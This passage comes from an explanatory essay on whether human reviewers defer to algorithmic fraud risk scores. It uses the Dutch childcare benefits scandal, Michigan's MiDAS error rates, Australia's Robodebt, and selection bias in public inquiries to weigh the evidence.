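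Suppose a mother received €12,000 in a year and should have paid €1,500 herself, but has receipts for only €1,300. The reviewer ignores the score and correctly finds that €200 is missing. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the mother then owes the government the full €12,000, which leaves her no better off than if the reviewer had copied the score.

The rule would also have made the model look more accurate than it was. Most families who pay a childminder every month will have lost a receipt or paid late at some point, so a determined official could find a fault in a large share of honest files. Each fault would count as a success for the model that selected the file. In a confidential draft, *Evaluatie van enkele maatregelen ter voorkoming van fouten* (2017), the benefits office, Belastingdienst/Toeslagen, set out mainly to measure how much money the teams handling these cases recovered. Staff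 who know they are measured this way have a reason to find faults, whether or not a file has a risk score.

The model wasn't the only reason parents came under suspicion. Many were suspected because investigators distrusted their childcare agency, and the office stopped payments to whole groups of the agency's customers. The number of wronged families therefore doesn't measure the model's mistakes, let alone how often reviewers deferred to it. The scandal shows that a human decision gives people little protection if the official doesn't know why she has the case and the law doesn't let her respond proportionately, but whether officials deferred to the score remains unknown.

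### Michigan's two error rates

The US state of Michigan provides a rare comparison between fraud findings made by software alone and findings in which staff took part. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for discrepancies between claimants' statements and other records and could issue fraud findings automatically. After claimants sued, the agency reviewed its findings from the system's first two years.

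| How the agency reached its finding of fraud | Findings reviewed | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In Michigan, cases that an employee had handled in some way had about half the error rate of cases with no staff involvement, which suggests that human review has some value. But the agency still wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people in these cases, and each faced penalties of up to four times the disputed amount.

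If both groups had started out alike, with 85 innocent people and 15 guilty ones in every hundred, staff would have had to do impressive work to produce this difference. If they caught all 15 guilty people, they could have wrongly accused only about 12 innocent ones, because 12 of the 27 accused is 44 percent. They would therefore have cleared about 73 of the 85 innocent people.

However, there is little reason to think the groups started out alike. MiDAS could find fraud simply because a claimant had not answered a questionnaire, and some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer used. If the software mostly kept those cases and staff received the ones in which somebody had replied, the error rates would have differed even if staff had approved everything they received. "Some staff involvement" is also a loose description that could cover both an employee who telephoned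 the employer and one who only pressed a button.

The table also leaves out people whom staff had cleared, because the agency reviewed only findings of fraud. Without them, nobody can calculate how often staff disagreed with the software. The figures are good evidence that removing staff was dangerous in Michigan, but weak evidence of how independently the remaining staff judged cases.

### Robodebt and the absence of review

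Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different problem from the failures it is often listed with. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a casual worker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those for which she had reported no income. The scheme would then treat the difference as a debt unless she could prove otherwise.

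Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* describes the result as the "indiscriminate issuance of erroneous debts". Officials used to investigate such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Because the scheme largely removed that step, it provides no evidence that officials defer to scores. Restoring the old check would have prevented many of the false debts. The Netherlands already had a human check, so an agency in the Dutch position has to change what its reviewers know and what the rules allow them to do.

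### Which systems outsiders hear about

Investigators can demand documents and question officials, so inquiries are useful for learning how a system failed. But they are a poor guide to how often systems fail, because nobody holds an inquiry into an office where reviewers cleared most of the wrongly referred cases.

Inquiries prompted by scandals can greatly overstate how often agency staff defer to risk scores. Suppose 100 agencies use risk scores, and staff at 20 of them mostly follow the score. If 10 of those 20 agencies and 2 of the other 80 have a public scandal, and each scandal leads to an inquiry, a researcher who read all 12 inquiries would find deferential staff in 10 of them. That is 83 percent of the agencies with inquiries, compared with 20 percent of all the agencies.

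Less notorious systems give a milder impression. The published figures for Universal Credit advances imply that reviewers approved many of the requests the model flagged, and staff in the Smart Check pilot must have disagreed with a fair number of its labels at some stage. But some failures get no publicity, and if the sums are small, journalists and lawyers may never ask about them.

Openness distorts the evidence in the opposite direction, because agencies that are confident in their staff are more likely to agree to outside scrutiny. Allegheny County told researchers about a fault in its own scoring, a disclosure that De-Arteaga and colleagues praised as unusual, and Douglas County let a research team film its meetings. The Polish figures, by contrast, come from a government that fought in court to keep its scoring rules secret.
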